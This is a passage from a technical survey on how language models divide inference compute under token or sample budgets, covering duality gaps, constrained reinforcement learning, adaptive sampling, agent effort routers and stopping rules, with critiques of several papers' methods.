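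The theorem also compares the classifier with the best policy for a larger budget B′, which allows for the classifier's mistakes, but the proof uses the dual bound for the original budget B. The theorem as printed therefore does not follow from its proof. The correct bound is Mε + λ(B′ − C) against the best policy for B′ and Mε + λ(B − C) against the best policy for B. In the second bound, the λ term adds only 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points at the values of λ found in the experiments.

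### At most one question needs a mixture

A weaker result does hold, and it is nearly as useful for large sets of questions. At a corner of the linear programme, all but at most one of the questions get a definite amount of compute. The programme for N questions has N conditions that make each question's probabilities sum to one, plus one budget condition. At a corner, the number of positive probabilities is at most the number of these conditions, N + 1. Every question needs at least one positive probability, so at most one question can have two.

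The operator can then give that one question the smaller of its two amounts. The new allocation is not random, stays within the budget, and loses less than one expected correct answer, so the gap in average accuracy is at most 1/N. For the 200 questions in each of Zhai and colleagues' test sets, that is half a percentage point, so the false proposition has little effect on their measured results. For 10,000 questions, it is a hundredth of a percentage point.

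The gap closes in the three-question example if the system receives four copies of the set A, B and C and a hard pool of 32,000 tokens. It can use the 7,000-token allocation for three of the sets and the 11,000-token allocation for the fourth, which uses exactly 32,000 tokens. The total score is 3 × 1.79 + 1.89 = 7.26, or 1.815 per set. The system doesn't need to flip a coin between the two allocations because it can use both, each on different questions.

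The general result behind this is the Shapley–Folkman lemma, which economists first used for markets in which buyers' preferences are not convex. Roughly, the sum of many sets is close to convex, however irregular each set is. More exactly, in m dimensions, any point in the convex hull of the sum can be written as a sum of one point from each set's convex hull, with all but at most m of those points coming from the sets themselves. *Refined Shapley-Folkman Lemma and Its Application in Duality Gap Estimation* (Bi and Tang, 2016) refines the lemma and uses it to bound duality gaps. In a problem with m shared linear constraints, the total gap is at most the sum of the m largest non-convexities among the separate parts.

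With one shared budget, the gap between the best summed accuracy and the dual bound can't exceed the greatest height of any question's concave envelope above its accuracy curve. Each curve must be drawn as a staircase that stays level until there are enough tokens for the next amount of reasoning. The greatest height is 0.04 for question A, 0.20 for B and 0.02 for C, so the gap is at most 0.20. A budget just under 4,000 tokens comes close to this limit, because each question still gets 1,000 tokens and the summed accuracy is 1.35, while the dual bound is almost 1.55.

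The number of constraints matters as much as the number of questions. A system with one average budget for samples and another for rounds of sampling needs at most two mixed questions. But if each answer has its own cap, there are as many constraints as questions, and the average gap may not shrink as questions are added. For example, if a thousand questions are all like the single-question example and each has its own cap of 8.5, average accuracy stays at 0.3 and the dual bound at 0.6.

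### Questions with a sharp threshold

The gap for a single question is largest when accuracy jumps at some amount of reasoning. Lee, Che and Peng (2025), in *How Well do LLMs Compress Their Own Chain-of-Thought?*, found evidence that this often happens. They tried 31 prompts for shortening the reasoning, such as "be concise", "only use bullet points" or a word limit, and report results for five models on three sets of mathematics problems. On one problem, nearly all of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's responses longer than about 53 tokens were right and nearly all shorter ones were wrong. This held whatever the style of the reasoning, for all but two of the 31 prompts.

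They call this threshold the token complexity of the question, the smallest number of tokens with which the model solves it. For each question, they chose the threshold that best separated right from wrong responses. The rule "right if and only if the response is at least this long" classified between 89.8% and 97.4% of responses correctly, depending on the model and the problem set. The rule also predicted each prompt's accuracy on a whole problem set with an average relative error of 1.4% to 6.3%.

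These figures make the thresholds look somewhat sharper than the evidence warrants. The researchers fitted each threshold to the same responses they used to test it. A question that the model always or never solves fits some threshold perfectly, so it can't be used to judge sharpness. This probably helps explain why the rule did best on the easy grade-school problems. The models were also not trained to produce long reasoning traces. When told to think step by step, none averaged more than 635 tokens, so the results may not carry over to traces of tens of thousands of tokens. The researchers warn that the pattern may also fail outside mathematics, for weaker models, or on very hard problems.

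If a question does have a threshold τ, a system under a penalty spends either τ tokens or none. Ignoring the small penalty for a bare answer, spending nothing is worth 0 and spending τ is worth 1 − λτ. Stopping partway to τ incurs a penalty without improving accuracy, and going past τ adds to the penalty with no further gain. The system therefore spends τ if τ is less than 1/λ and nothing otherwise. With λ = 0.1 per thousand tokens, it attempts every question whose threshold is below 10,000 tokens.

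The choice is still all or nothing when the threshold is gradual. Suppose the number of tokens a question needs varies uniformly between 3,000 and 5,000 from one attempt to the next. Accuracy is then 0 up to 3,000 tokens and rises linearly to 1 at 5,000. Each token in that range adds the same accuracy, so if the first is worth its penalty, so is the last. All 5,000 tokens together raise accuracy by 1, so the system uses them all if λ is below 0.2 per thousand tokens and uses none if λ is above that.

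For a set of questions with known thresholds, Lee and colleagues show that the best way to use an average budget is to solve the questions in order of token complexity, lowest first, until the budget runs out. This is a knapsack problem, where the goal is to fit the most valuable items into a limited space. Such problems are usually hard, but this one is easy because every question counts the same. A penalty of λ per token produces the same order, with 1/λ as the cut-off.

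A duality gap does not always mean that the penalty finds a worse allocation. Suppose four questions have thresholds of 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 tokens and share a pool of 6,000. No allocation solves more than two of them, and any penalty between 0.25 and 0.5 per thousand tokens achieves this by selecting the two with the lowest thresholds. The dual bound is 2.75, because the remaining 3,000 tokens would cover three quarters of the third question. The gap comes entirely from these leftover tokens, which are too few to solve another question. In the three-question example, by contrast, a better allocation existed and the penalty did not find it.

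A pool of many such questions has a nearly concave frontier even though each question's own curve is a single step. Solving one more question uses τ tokens and raises average accuracy by 1/N, so the slope at each step is proportional to 1/τ. The frontier starts with the questions that need the fewest tokens, so the slopes fall from left to right. The corners of the frontier therefore lie on a concave curve, and between corners the frontier is at most 1/N below that curve.

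Lee and colleagues use this frontier to estimate how much reasoning a model could save. On a set of 500 competition problems, GPT-4o wrote 635 tokens on average when told to think step by step and 505 when told to be concise. The estimated thresholds imply that an average of 172 tokens would be enough to reach its highest attainable accuracy. Practical systems are unlikely to match this, because each question's threshold would have to be known in advance and the trace would have to be exactly that length.

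### Inverse cost as a measure of efficiency

A budget and a penalty can also give different answers because of how efficiency is measured, independently of any threshold. Measuring efficiency as the inverse of cost, as in Wu and colleagues' example, leaves the budget problem unchanged but changes the penalised problem, because its objective adds efficiency with weight α.

Suppose accuracy on a question is 1 − exp(−c/2), where c is the number of tokens used, in thousands. This curve is smooth and has diminishing returns throughout, so a constant penalty per token can give the same answer as a budget. With a budget of 4,000 tokens, the best accuracy is 0.865. A penalty of 0.068 per thousand tokens leads to the same point, with no duality gap.

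If the efficiency term is instead 1/c, with α = 0.2, the score at c = 4 is 0.865 + 0.05, or about 0.91. At c = 0.1, or 100 tokens, accuracy is only 0.049, but the efficiency term adds 2, so the score is 2.05. At 10 tokens the score is above 20. The score grows without limit as c approaches 0, so the objective rewards a model for barely reasoning.

Changing α does not fix this. With c in thousands of tokens, the slopes of the accuracy curve and the efficiency term cancel where α = ½c²·exp(−c/2), and for every c below 4 this point is a local minimum of the score. At c = 4, the score levels off momentarily but falls on both sides. So no positive α makes a cost of 4,000 tokens or less even a local maximum. The same failure appears in the dual bound, which is infinite for any positive α and 1 for α = 0, leaving a gap of 0.135 at a budget of 4,000 tokens.

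A minimum cost can hide the problem. If every answer must use at least 1,000 tokens, the score with α = 0.2 is 0.59 at that length and reaches its maximum of 1.01 near 11,700 tokens, nearly three times the intended budget. Whether the objective leads to too little reasoning or too much therefore depends on the shortest answer the system allows, which would hardly matter if the penalty were proportional to cost.

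A relaxation depends on how one writes the constraint. Limits on cost, on its square and on its inverse can all describe the same budget for a single answer, but each leads to a different penalty on the next token.

### What reinforcement learning theory guarantees

When a model controls its own reasoning, each token it chooses affects both the answer and the amount of compute used. Constrained reinforcement learning covers such problems, where the goal is to maximise one long-run reward while keeping others within limits. Here, a state is the question plus the text so far, and an action is the next token.

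Paternain, Chamon and colleagues proved in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) that these problems have no duality gap if the policy can be any randomised rule. The result requires that rewards are bounded and that at least one policy meets every limit with room to spare. The proof describes a policy by its occupation measure, which records how often the policy visits each state and takes each action there, with later steps counting for less. Total reward and total cost are both linear in the occupation measure. Any weighted average of two policies' occupation measures is also the occupation measure of some policy. The frontier is therefore concave, as it was with the biased coin.

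Their result concerns rewards that a discount factor shrinks at each step, whereas a token budget counts every token equally. Altman (1998) studied the Lagrangian approach for total expected cost, which is closer to a token budget, and derived a linear programme dual to the one that gives the optimal values and policies.

The number of limits bounds how much randomness an optimal policy needs. *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* shows that, in problems with finitely many states and K limits on long-run average cost, an optimal policy never needs to randomise in more than K states. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* shows that, for discounted rewards with M limits, some optimal policy uses at most M more actions than a policy without randomness. Both results parallel the rule that one budget requires at most one mixed question.

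When the gap is zero, the best values agree, but solving the penalised problem may still yield a policy that exceeds the budget. In the single-question example, the right penalty weight is 0.04, which gives the low-compute option, the high-compute option and every mixture of the two the same net value. The policy that always spends 16 is therefore as good a solution of the penalised problem as the fair coin, although it spends nearly twice the budget.

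*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with the same difficulty. An agent moves between a base and two regions, must spend at least a third of its time in each region, and should otherwise stay at the base. Choosing at random between the two available moves solves the problem. If the three places have unequal weights, the agent goes as often as it can to whichever is worth most and neglects a region. If the weights are equal, every policy earns the same reward, so maximizing reward doesn't single out a policy that meets the requirements. The paper's remedy is to keep adjusting the weights while the agent acts. The agent then switches between extreme policies and meets the time requirements on average, even though no single policy it uses need meet them.

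The exact theorem doesn't cover a single trained network, because the network's parameters may not be able to express every randomised rule. Paternain and colleagues prove a second theorem for this case. If the network can imitate any policy to within an error ε in every state, the loss from solving the penalised problem is at most proportional to ε/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. They conclude that using a network loses almost nothing.

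For long reasoning traces, this guarantee is weak. A discount factor of 0.999 corresponds to a horizon of about a thousand tokens, and ε/(1 − γ) is then a thousand times ε. Even if ε is only 0.001, the bound allows a loss of at least 1 when the reward for a correct answer is 1. Accuracy cannot fall by more than that, so the bound is uninformative, though actual losses may be far smaller. *ConstrainedSQL* (2025), which trains language models to write database queries under several constraints, reaches a similar theoretical result, in which the gap depends mainly on how well the network's parameters cover the space of policies and vanishes if they cover it completely.

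Training adds another source of error, because the theorems concern the best policy at each penalty weight and reinforcement learning may find only a good one. Paternain and colleagues tested this on a small grid where an agent had to reach a goal while avoiding an unsafe bridge. The duality gap effectively vanished when they computed the best policy exactly at each step. It shrank more slowly when they used a single approximate training step, and it grew when they made the policy's description of the grid coarser. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) similarly notes that the exact optimum over all possible policies may be unattainable for large language models.

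A randomised mixture of two trained models is simple to run, because a coin flip can decide which one to use. Averaging their parameters gives a different model, which need not behave like the mixture. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues note that the average in the theory is over policies, and that storing every model from a training run is impractical. A single model could in principle learn to randomise, for example by choosing at random between a short and a long style in its first few tokens, but the penalty does not reward the right odds over any others.

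The zero-gap result also assumes that the limit applies to a known environment. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example where the limit must hold across a range of possible environments and the duality gap is positive. The gap returns to zero when the range narrows to a single environment. The theorem therefore applies if an operator wants average compute use to stay below B for one known mix of questions, but not if it must stay below B whatever questions users send.

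## How does one price of compute divide effort across questions?

A system should keep adding compute to a question as long as the next unit raises the chance of a correct answer by more than λ. If questions carry different point values, the gain is the increase in probability times the question's points. A unit that raises the probability by 0.02 then adds 0.2 expected points on a ten-point question and 0.02 on a one-point question.

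Checking one unit of compute at a time is enough when each unit adds less than the one before. When gains come in jumps, the system has to consider several units together. With a majority vote, for example, it has to compare the joint gain from the second and third samples with 2λ.

### Why difficulty alone does not settle the amount

Let p be the chance that a single sample is correct. If a question has two possible answers, taking a majority vote over three samples instead of using one changes accuracy by p(1 − p)(2p − 1). The change is negative below p = 0.5, zero at p = 0.5 and p = 1, and largest near p = 0.79, where it reaches 9.6 percentage points.

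The pattern is different if the system has a reliable checker, such as tests for a program, because one right sample is then enough. The chance of at least one right sample in b attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^b, and the b-th attempt adds p(1 − p)^(b−1) to that chance. This table shows the best number of samples at a price of 0.01 per sample, if the system may also decline to answer.

| Chance that one sample is right | Samples with a two-answer vote | Samples with a checker |
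|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 3 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 7 | 3 |
| 0.6 | 11 | 5 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 8 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 22 |
| 0.02 | 1 | 35 |
| 0.005 | 0 | 0 |

In both columns, the easiest and hardest questions get little compute, and the questions in between get most of it. These middle questions are the ones at 0.6 to 0.8 with a vote and at 0.02 to 0.1 with a checker. The range also changes with the price. At 0.05 per sample, the question at 0.1 in the checker column gets seven samples and the question at 0.02 gets none.

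Two equally difficult questions can also respond differently to extra compute. If a model is right 35% of the time and always makes the same mistake otherwise, voting lowers its accuracy. If its wrong answers are scattered over many values, the right answer is the most common one and a large vote will nearly always select it. Dividing compute well therefore requires an estimate of how accuracy on each question changes with compute, which a difficulty rating does not provide.

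### From measured gains to a classifier

Zhai and colleagues measure these changes directly. They estimate accuracy at a given number of samples by dividing the 48 responses to a question into groups of that size and finding the share of groups whose vote is correct. They then label each question with its best number of samples at the price that meets the budget, and call this allocation the oracle.

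A classifier is then trained to predict the label of a new question from 16 features. Fifteen describe the text, such as its length, how many numbers it contains and whether it mentions percentages. The last is an estimate of the model's uncertainty from one call that uses little compute.

The classifier is a gradient-boosted machine, which adds up many small decision trees. It trains in under a second, so nearly all the work is in collecting the responses, 9,600 for each pairing of model and question set. The experiments tested DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-7B on 200 competition problems from MATH, and DeepSeek-V3 alone on 200 problems from GSM8K.

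With DeepSeek-V3 on MATH and an average budget of three samples, the results were:

| Allocation | Samples used per question | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Same number for every question | 2.00 | 51.7% |
| Random number | 2.98 | 53.4% |
| More for longer questions | 3.02 | 52.9% |
| Classifier | 2.73 | 57.5% |
| Oracle | 3.02 | 58.6% |

The oracle gives 69% of the questions one sample each. It gives another 7% sixteen samples each, which adds up to roughly 40% of all the samples.

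The experiment used MATH questions from difficulty levels 2 to 4. Going from one sample to sixteen raised DeepSeek-V3's accuracy by 5.2 points at level 2, 7.2 at level 3 and 2.9 at level 4. The other two models also gained most at level 3. These differences are modest, and Zhai and colleagues separated the questions much better by grouping them by the shape of their accuracy curves. In one group, accuracy rose from about 35% with one sample to about 90% with sixteen. At an average budget of two samples per question, that group received nearly all the allocations of four or more, while over 90% of the questions in both the easy and the hard groups got one sample.

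### How much of the gain is real?

The classifier's 5.8-point lead over equal allocation is partly due to a weak baseline. Equal allocation could use only 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 samples, so with a budget of three it left a third unspent and used two samples, which are no better than one. Random allocation is a fairer baseline because it spent almost the full budget, and the classifier's lead over it was 4.1 points. On GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-7B, the lead over random allocation was 3.9 points.

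The oracle's score is probably also too high, for a reason separate from the flaw in the paper's duality proof. Forty-eight responses make only three groups of sixteen, so the estimated accuracy at sixteen samples is always 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. If the model is evenly split between two answers to a question, voting can't help, but all three groups will still vote correctly by luck one time in eight. Accuracy on that question then appears to rise by about 40 points with fifteen more samples, or 2.7 points per sample, well above the price of 0.8 points. The oracle therefore assigns the question sixteen samples, and the lucky votes count as a success because the evaluation uses the same responses.

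Zhai and colleagues report that the classifier matches the oracle's label on 91% to 99% of questions, but it is unclear how well it handles new ones, because these figures probably cover all 200 questions, including the 160 used for training. They trained it on 80% of the questions in each of three random splits, and accuracy varied by only about a tenth of a point. If they had scored only the 40 questions left out each time, accuracy should have varied by several points, because each split leaves out different questions.

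If so, the match rates are weak evidence of performance on new questions. For DeepSeek-V3 at a budget of three, the rate was 93.3%, or about 187 of 200 questions. A hundred decision trees can easily memorise 160 labels. If they did, that would leave about 27 matches among the 40 new questions, or 67%, slightly below the 69% that always drawing one sample would achieve.

A separate test of five kinds of classifier gives lower figures. It pooled the three models and three budgets on MATH and held out a fifth of the cases. The gradient-boosted machine matched the oracle on 82% of them, compared with 75% for a classifier that always chose one sample, and its answers were about five points more accurate. But each question appears nine times in the pool, once for each combination of model and budget. The researchers describe the splits only as random, which would put copies of the same question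 in both the training and test data. The paper's analysis of which features matter also includes the model's measured single-sample accuracy, which can't be known for a new question and is missing from the main list of 16.

The experiments are good evidence that questions differ greatly in how much they gain from voting, but weak evidence that counting the words and numbers in a question can predict that gain.

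### Predicting the gain from the model's own state

*Learning How Hard to Think* (Damani, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2024) introduced a better-tested predictor eighteen months earlier. The paper poses the same problem of maximising average reward under an average budget, although Zhai and colleagues describe themselves as the first to formalise it this way. Its predictor uses the model's hidden state, the numbers the network has already computed while processing the question. A small network on top of that state, or a light fine-tuning of the model itself, estimates how much each additional sample would add.

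An allocation procedure then ranks the predicted gain from each sample across a batch of questions and allocates samples in that order, largest gain first, until the budget runs out. It needs no explicit price, but the last gain chosen plays the same role as λ, because every chosen sample adds at least that much and no remaining sample adds more. This greedy procedure is optimal if gains shrink with each sample, which is always true with a checker. With majority voting, it could stop at one sample because the second adds nothing.

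The mathematics experiment used Mathstral-7B, with 15,000 questions for training and another 3,000 for testing. With budgets of eight or more samples per question, adaptive allocation matched the success rate of equal allocation with 25–50% less compute. With smaller budgets, the improvement was marginal. The predictor correctly classified questions as above or below the median 84% of the time.

These savings depend on a perfect checker. A question counted as solved if any sample was right, and judging that requires knowing the answer. Damani and colleagues acknowledge that such a checker generally won't be available for mathematics. Programs are a more realistic case because tests can check them. On programming problems, adaptive allocation did much better than equal allocation below eight samples per problem but worse at high budgets.

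The cause was small errors in predicting success rates near zero. The model never solved about half of the programming problems, compared with 5% of the mathematics questions. At a price of 0.001 per sample, a problem with a success rate of 1% should get 230 samples, while a problem with a rate of 0% should get none. A predictor that mistakes the second kind for the first wastes hundreds of samples on each such problem. To avoid this, Damani and colleagues sorted problems into bins of similar predicted difficulty and gave every problem in a bin the same number of samples. This beat equal allocation at every budget, because the bin with the impossible problems had a low average gain and so received few samples.

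As the budget grew, samples shifted towards harder questions, with most going to the easy and medium thirds at the lowest budget and to the hard third at the highest. Zhai and colleagues found that hard questions mostly kept a single sample. The two results are consistent because a checker can pick out one right answer among many wrong ones, whereas voting works only if the right answer is the most common.

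For ordinary chat, where a second model scored the responses, adaptive allocation saved at most 10% of the compute. It saved 25–40% when the test included only the questions whose responses varied most or least in quality. Adaptive allocation saves little if extra compute improves the responses to all the questions by about the same amount.

### Pricing the length of a single answer

Wan and colleagues put a price, λ, on tokens rather than samples. Their method, CLEAR, assumes that a question gains nothing until the answer reaches a threshold of τ tokens. After that, the benefit of d further tokens is αd·exp(−βd), which rises quickly, levels off and eventually falls. α sets how steeply the benefit rises and β sets how soon it fades. The best d is where the slope of this curve equals λ. If the benefit there is less than λ times the total length, τ + d, the question gets no tokens.

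A small language model predicts τ for each question from its text, while α and β are the same for all questions in a batch. Every question that gets any tokens therefore gets its predicted threshold plus the same number of extra tokens. The questions that get none are those with the longest predicted answers.

Abandoning questions helps most when tokens are scarce. On a mixed stream of 500 mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B had the following accuracy:

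| Average tokens per question | Equal caps | CLEAR |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 3.0% | 14.6% |
| 512 | 12.4% | 16.4% |
| 1,024 | 17.4% | 18.8% |
| 2,048 | 21.6% | 22.8% |

Equal caps of 256 tokens cut off most answers, so this baseline is easy to beat. A simpler rule, which accepts questions in order of predicted answer length, shortest first, until the budget is full, scored 14.2% at 256 tokens. Nearly all the gain at that budget comes from dropping questions with long predicted answers, and very little from solving for the price.

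The predictor learns from the lengths of the model's own solutions, correct or not, so it can identify questions that will take many tokens but not questions the model will answer quickly and wrongly.

### A budgeted router for agents

An agent that takes many turns on a task can also vary its effort between turns. In *Measure Then Revise* (2026), Sah, Sah and colleagues tested this on τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent handles simulated customer-service conversations by looking up and changing records. The agent, gpt-oss-120b, could use low, medium or high reasoning effort. A second language model wrote a router, a program of at most 150 lines that chose the effort for each turn. The router could also have the agent redo a turn at higher effort before the agent acted.

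The budget for average output tokens per conversation was twice what the agent used at constant low effort. Five models wrote 180 routers. On tasks not used in the search, 172 of them beat constant low effort, but 109 exceeded the budget. A router's code does not show how often its rules will apply, so its author can't easily predict how many tokens the agent will use.

To bring the routers within budget, the researchers ran each one on a sample of conversations, measured the tokens used at each effort level, and asked the model that wrote it to revise the code. They told the model to cut effort where it helped least, which is the marginal-gain rule. When GLM-5.3 wrote the routers, revision reduced the number over budget from 38 of 72 to 2. In the runs examined in detail, revision cut high-effort turns by 71% and left the number of medium-effort turns almost unchanged. This fits how much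 the agent gained from extra effort. Over all 115 test tasks, going from low to medium effort throughout added 6.7 points and used 1.68 times the tokens, while going to high added only 2.9 more points and used 4.4 times the tokens.

Compared with constant low effort, the final routers raised the success rate by 11.6 points on average and used 1.79 times the tokens. Using medium effort on every turn raised it by 9.1 points and used 1.64 times the tokens. The gain per extra token is almost the same, and Sah and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in success rate between the two. Their routers stay within a budget automatically, but the experiment does not show that varying effort between turns is better than choosing one good setting.

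They also trained a router with an explicit price on tokens, which they adjusted during training. Averaged over three runs, it gained 6.8 points and used 1.37 times as many tokens. But the runs produced very different policies. One used medium effort almost everywhere, another used low effort almost everywhere, and the third stayed close to its starting policy. None of them learned to tell which turns needed more reasoning.

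### Do models ration compute unaided?

All these methods use a separate program to allocate compute. A model could in principle do this alone, since it can read all the questions and judge which are worth attempting. *Thinking Hard, Not Smart* (Fan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving models exams of 5, 10 or 20 mathematics questions, with one token budget per exam. The prompt stated the budget, the points for each question and the aim of maximising the total score. The model could answer in any order and skip any question.

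The researchers used 50 exams of each length, reusing the same questions with different orders and point values. They tested seven open-weight models: two distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1, three sizes of Qwen3, and the Flash and Pro versions of DeepSeek-V4. They split each reasoning trace by question and measured rank correlations, which run from −1 to 1 and are near 0 when two quantities are unrelated.

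| Correlation of tokens spent on a question with | 5 questions | 10 questions | 20 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its position in the exam | −0.17 | −0.38 | −0.48 |
| Its difficulty | +0.33 | +0.26 | +0.11 |
| Its point value | 0.00 | +0.04 | +0.11 |

The models mostly worked on the questions in order and ran out of tokens before the end. In exams of 20 questions, the five smaller models did substantial work on 40% of the questions on average, DeepSeek-V4 Pro on 29% and DeepSeek-V4 Flash on 23%.

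If all questions are worth the same and a model can't tell which are quick, working through them in order is as good as any other order. The weak response to point values is better evidence of poor rationing than working in order is, because the values were in the prompt. Suppose a budget covers four questions out of 20, each question takes the same number of tokens, and the values are random whole numbers from 1 to 15. The first four questions are worth 8 points each on average, and the four most valuable are worth nearly 14.

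To check which questions the models chose, Fan and colleagues had each model answer every question separately with up to 40,960 tokens. They ranked the questions by points per token and gave a rank of zero to any question the model got wrong. In exams of ten questions with random point values, sorted from easy to hard, the questions models worked on overlapped with the top of this ranking by 59%, exactly what chance would give. The overlap with the earliest questions was 76%. About a third of the tokens went to questions that the same model had failed when answering them separately. Even a good planner would fall well short of full overlap, because a single attempt is a noisy measure of what it takes to answer a question, but it should do better than chance.

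The practical loss depends on the length of the exam. The researchers compared the shared budget with separate prompts that gave each question an equal share of the tokens. With five questions, the models scored 2.6 points higher out of 100 under the shared budget. They scored 0.4 points lower with ten questions and 5.0 points lower with twenty, where all seven models did worse. Part of that loss may come from handling twenty questions in one prompt rather than from how the models divided the tokens.

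When told to plan their token use in exams of 20 questions, the five smaller models did substantial work on 54% of the questions, up from 40%. A hint that questions could be skipped had a smaller effect, and a hint to recheck answers had no effect or a slightly negative one. The models did not use planning to direct tokens to the valuable questions. The correlation between tokens and points fell from 0.16 to 0.08, and the models still worked largely in the order of the exam.

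Models differ in how strongly they tend to follow the given order of questions and in how much this hurts their scores. When the hardest questions came first and were worth the least, the two DeepSeek-V4 models still tended to start at the top, and they scored 16 to 19 points lower than when the easy questions came first. The five smaller models mostly lost little or nothing. Qwen3-32B tended to work backwards from the end of the exam and scored two points higher. Fan and colleagues tested none of the leading closed models, which may behave differently.

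### Training models to share a budget

Zhao, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *ROI-Reasoning*, trained a model to ration tokens across the questions in an exam. They first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to begin each answer by predicting its length: under 256 tokens, 256 to 512, or more than 512. A fourth label meant the model would skip the question. They then used reinforcement learning on three-question exams capped at 1,024 tokens in total. The model earned a reward for a question only if both its answer and its predicted length were correct. It had to take the questions in the given order, so it could learn to skip questions but not to reorder them.

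On exams with the hardest questions first and a cap of 512 tokens, the model's average score rose from 0.15 to 0.93 out of 3 after training. DeepSeek-V3.2, which is more than 400 times as large, scored 0.49 without such training. With a cap of 1,024 tokens, training raised the smaller model's score from 0.49 to 1.12.

Most of this improvement did not depend on predicting length. When Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on correct solutions, without the length labels or reinforcement learning, it scored 0.76 at 512 tokens. When they added reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers, still without the labels, it scored 1.19 at 1,024 tokens, the best result at that cap, but only 0.68 at 512. The labels helped at 512 tokens, a cap the model had not seen in training, but gave no advantage at 1,024, the cap used in training.

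In *Plan and Budget*, Lin, Zeng and colleagues (2026) divide tokens within one question rather than across questions. They split a complex question into parts, give each part a share of the tokens according to its estimated complexity, and report using up to 39% fewer tokens. When Zhao and colleagues applied a version of this method to their exams, the untrained model's score at 512 tokens rose from 0.15 to 0.16. The method does not include a way to decide whether to attempt a question.

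Agents also seem to need training to manage a budget. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) found that untrained models with 4 and 9 billion parameters struggled to complete tasks within a budget even when the prompt gave both the total and the remaining amount. The paper proposes training one model on many budgets, with each budget as a separate constraint, so staying well within a loose budget does not make up for overspending a tight one.

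## When should a system stop reasoning about a question?

Most of the allocation methods above fix the amount of compute before the model starts on a question. In *Interpretable Adaptive Sampling for LLM Test-Time Scaling*, for example, Kashaniyan and Jannesari (2026) choose the number of samples based on features of the prompt. A system can instead decide when to stop based on what the model has produced so far. If the first five samples all agree, a sixth is unlikely to change the answer, but the system could not have determined that from the question alone.

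### The stopping rule

Call the question, together with everything the model has generated for it, the state s. Let a(s) be the probability that the model is right if it answers now, and c the cost of one more step, such as a paragraph of reasoning or another sample. The system can answer now, which is worth a(s), or pay λc to reach a new state s′ and face the same choice there. The value of a state is the larger of the two:

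V(s) = max{ a(s), E[V(s′)] − λc }

E[V(s′)] is the average value of the states that the next step might lead to. *OS-Pruner* (Ehab, El Gadarri and colleagues, 2026) applies this equation, a Bellman equation, to reasoning traces. The system should stop when a(s) is at least as large as the other term. The equation leaves out compute already used, because neither stopping nor continuing can recover it. If traces have a maximum length, the values can be calculated backwards from the end, where V(s) = a(s).

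With the same penalty weight λ as in the earlier sections, the penalised objective still splits into one problem per question, but the amount of compute can now depend on what the model generates. Everett's theorem still applies, so no stopping rule that uses the same or less compute on average is more accurate than the one that optimises this objective. *State of Thought Enables Endogenous Reasoning* (2026) concludes from a similar equation that a fixed reasoning depth is not enough when the gain from another step varies between traces.

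Many systems stop once the current answer is likely enough to be right, which ignores the value of continuing. Ehab and colleagues prove that such a threshold can do arbitrarily badly compared with the best rule, even if the system knows the probability of being right, a(s), exactly. In their example, two equally common states have the same low chance of being right, say 1%. One more step produces the right answer in the first state, while continuing in the second takes nine steps, with no chance to stop on the way, and ends in a wrong answer. With a penalty of 0.1 per step, the best rule continues only in the first state and gets an average reward of 0.455. A threshold treats both states alike and gets at most 0.01. Real traces are unlikely to be this extreme, but a low chance of being right can mean either that the model is close to a solution or that more reasoning is unlikely to help.

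### Looking only one step ahead

The exact rule requires a forecast of every later state. A simpler rule looks one step ahead and continues only if the expected gain exceeds the price:

E[a(s′)] − a(s) > λc

This one-step rule can stop too early. Suppose the current answer is right with probability 0.50. The next thousand tokens would set up a check without changing that probability, and the thousand after that would complete the check and raise it to 0.70. With a penalty of λ = 0.05 per thousand tokens, the rule stops at a value of 0.50 because the next step adds a penalty without improving accuracy. Taking both steps would give a higher value of 0.70 − 0.10 = 0.60.

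Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012) prove in *Selecting Computations* that the one-step rule can stop too early but never continues when the best rule would stop. Its decision to stop is right if it would also stop in every state that could follow.

The idea of weighing the benefit of more computation against the time and resources it uses is much older than language models. Hay and colleagues trace it to 1968, when James Matheson formulated the choice of computations as a decision problem and I. J. Good proposed controlling chess search this way. In *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, Russell and Wefald derived a formula for the expected value of a search step in a game, treating each step as if it were the last. They showed that this assumption is "untenable in general", but their program still soundly beat a standard search method at Othello while examining far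 fewer positions.

Later work calls this quantity the value of computation but defines it in two ways. *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024) defines it as the expected improvement in the best available action after one computation, minus the cost of that computation. *Learning to select computations* (2017) also includes the gains and costs of continuing optimally afterwards. Both papers recommend stopping when no computation has positive value. This is the exact rule under the 2017 definition, but under the 2024 definition it repeats the one-step rule's mistake.

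Graves (2016), in *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks*, added a penalty for computation to the training loss. A recurrent network processes its input piece by piece, and Graves let it repeat its computation on one piece before moving to the next. After each repetition, the network outputs a halting value between 0 and 1, and it moves on when these values sum to at least 0.99. The training loss is the prediction error plus τ times a "ponder cost", where τ plays the role of λ. The ponder cost is the number of repetitions plus a remainder that lets gradient descent adjust it.

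In one of Graves's tests, networks had to determine whether a list of up to 64 numbers contained an odd number of ones. Networks without the extra steps were wrong almost 40% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. With τ at 0.03 or below, average error fell below 5%, but networks with overly high penalties did not learn the task. Graves had to choose τ by hand and found the behaviour sensitive to it. *PonderNet* (2021) pointed out another weakness, that the training signal from the cost is biased because it reaches only the last step.

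### A vote that stops early

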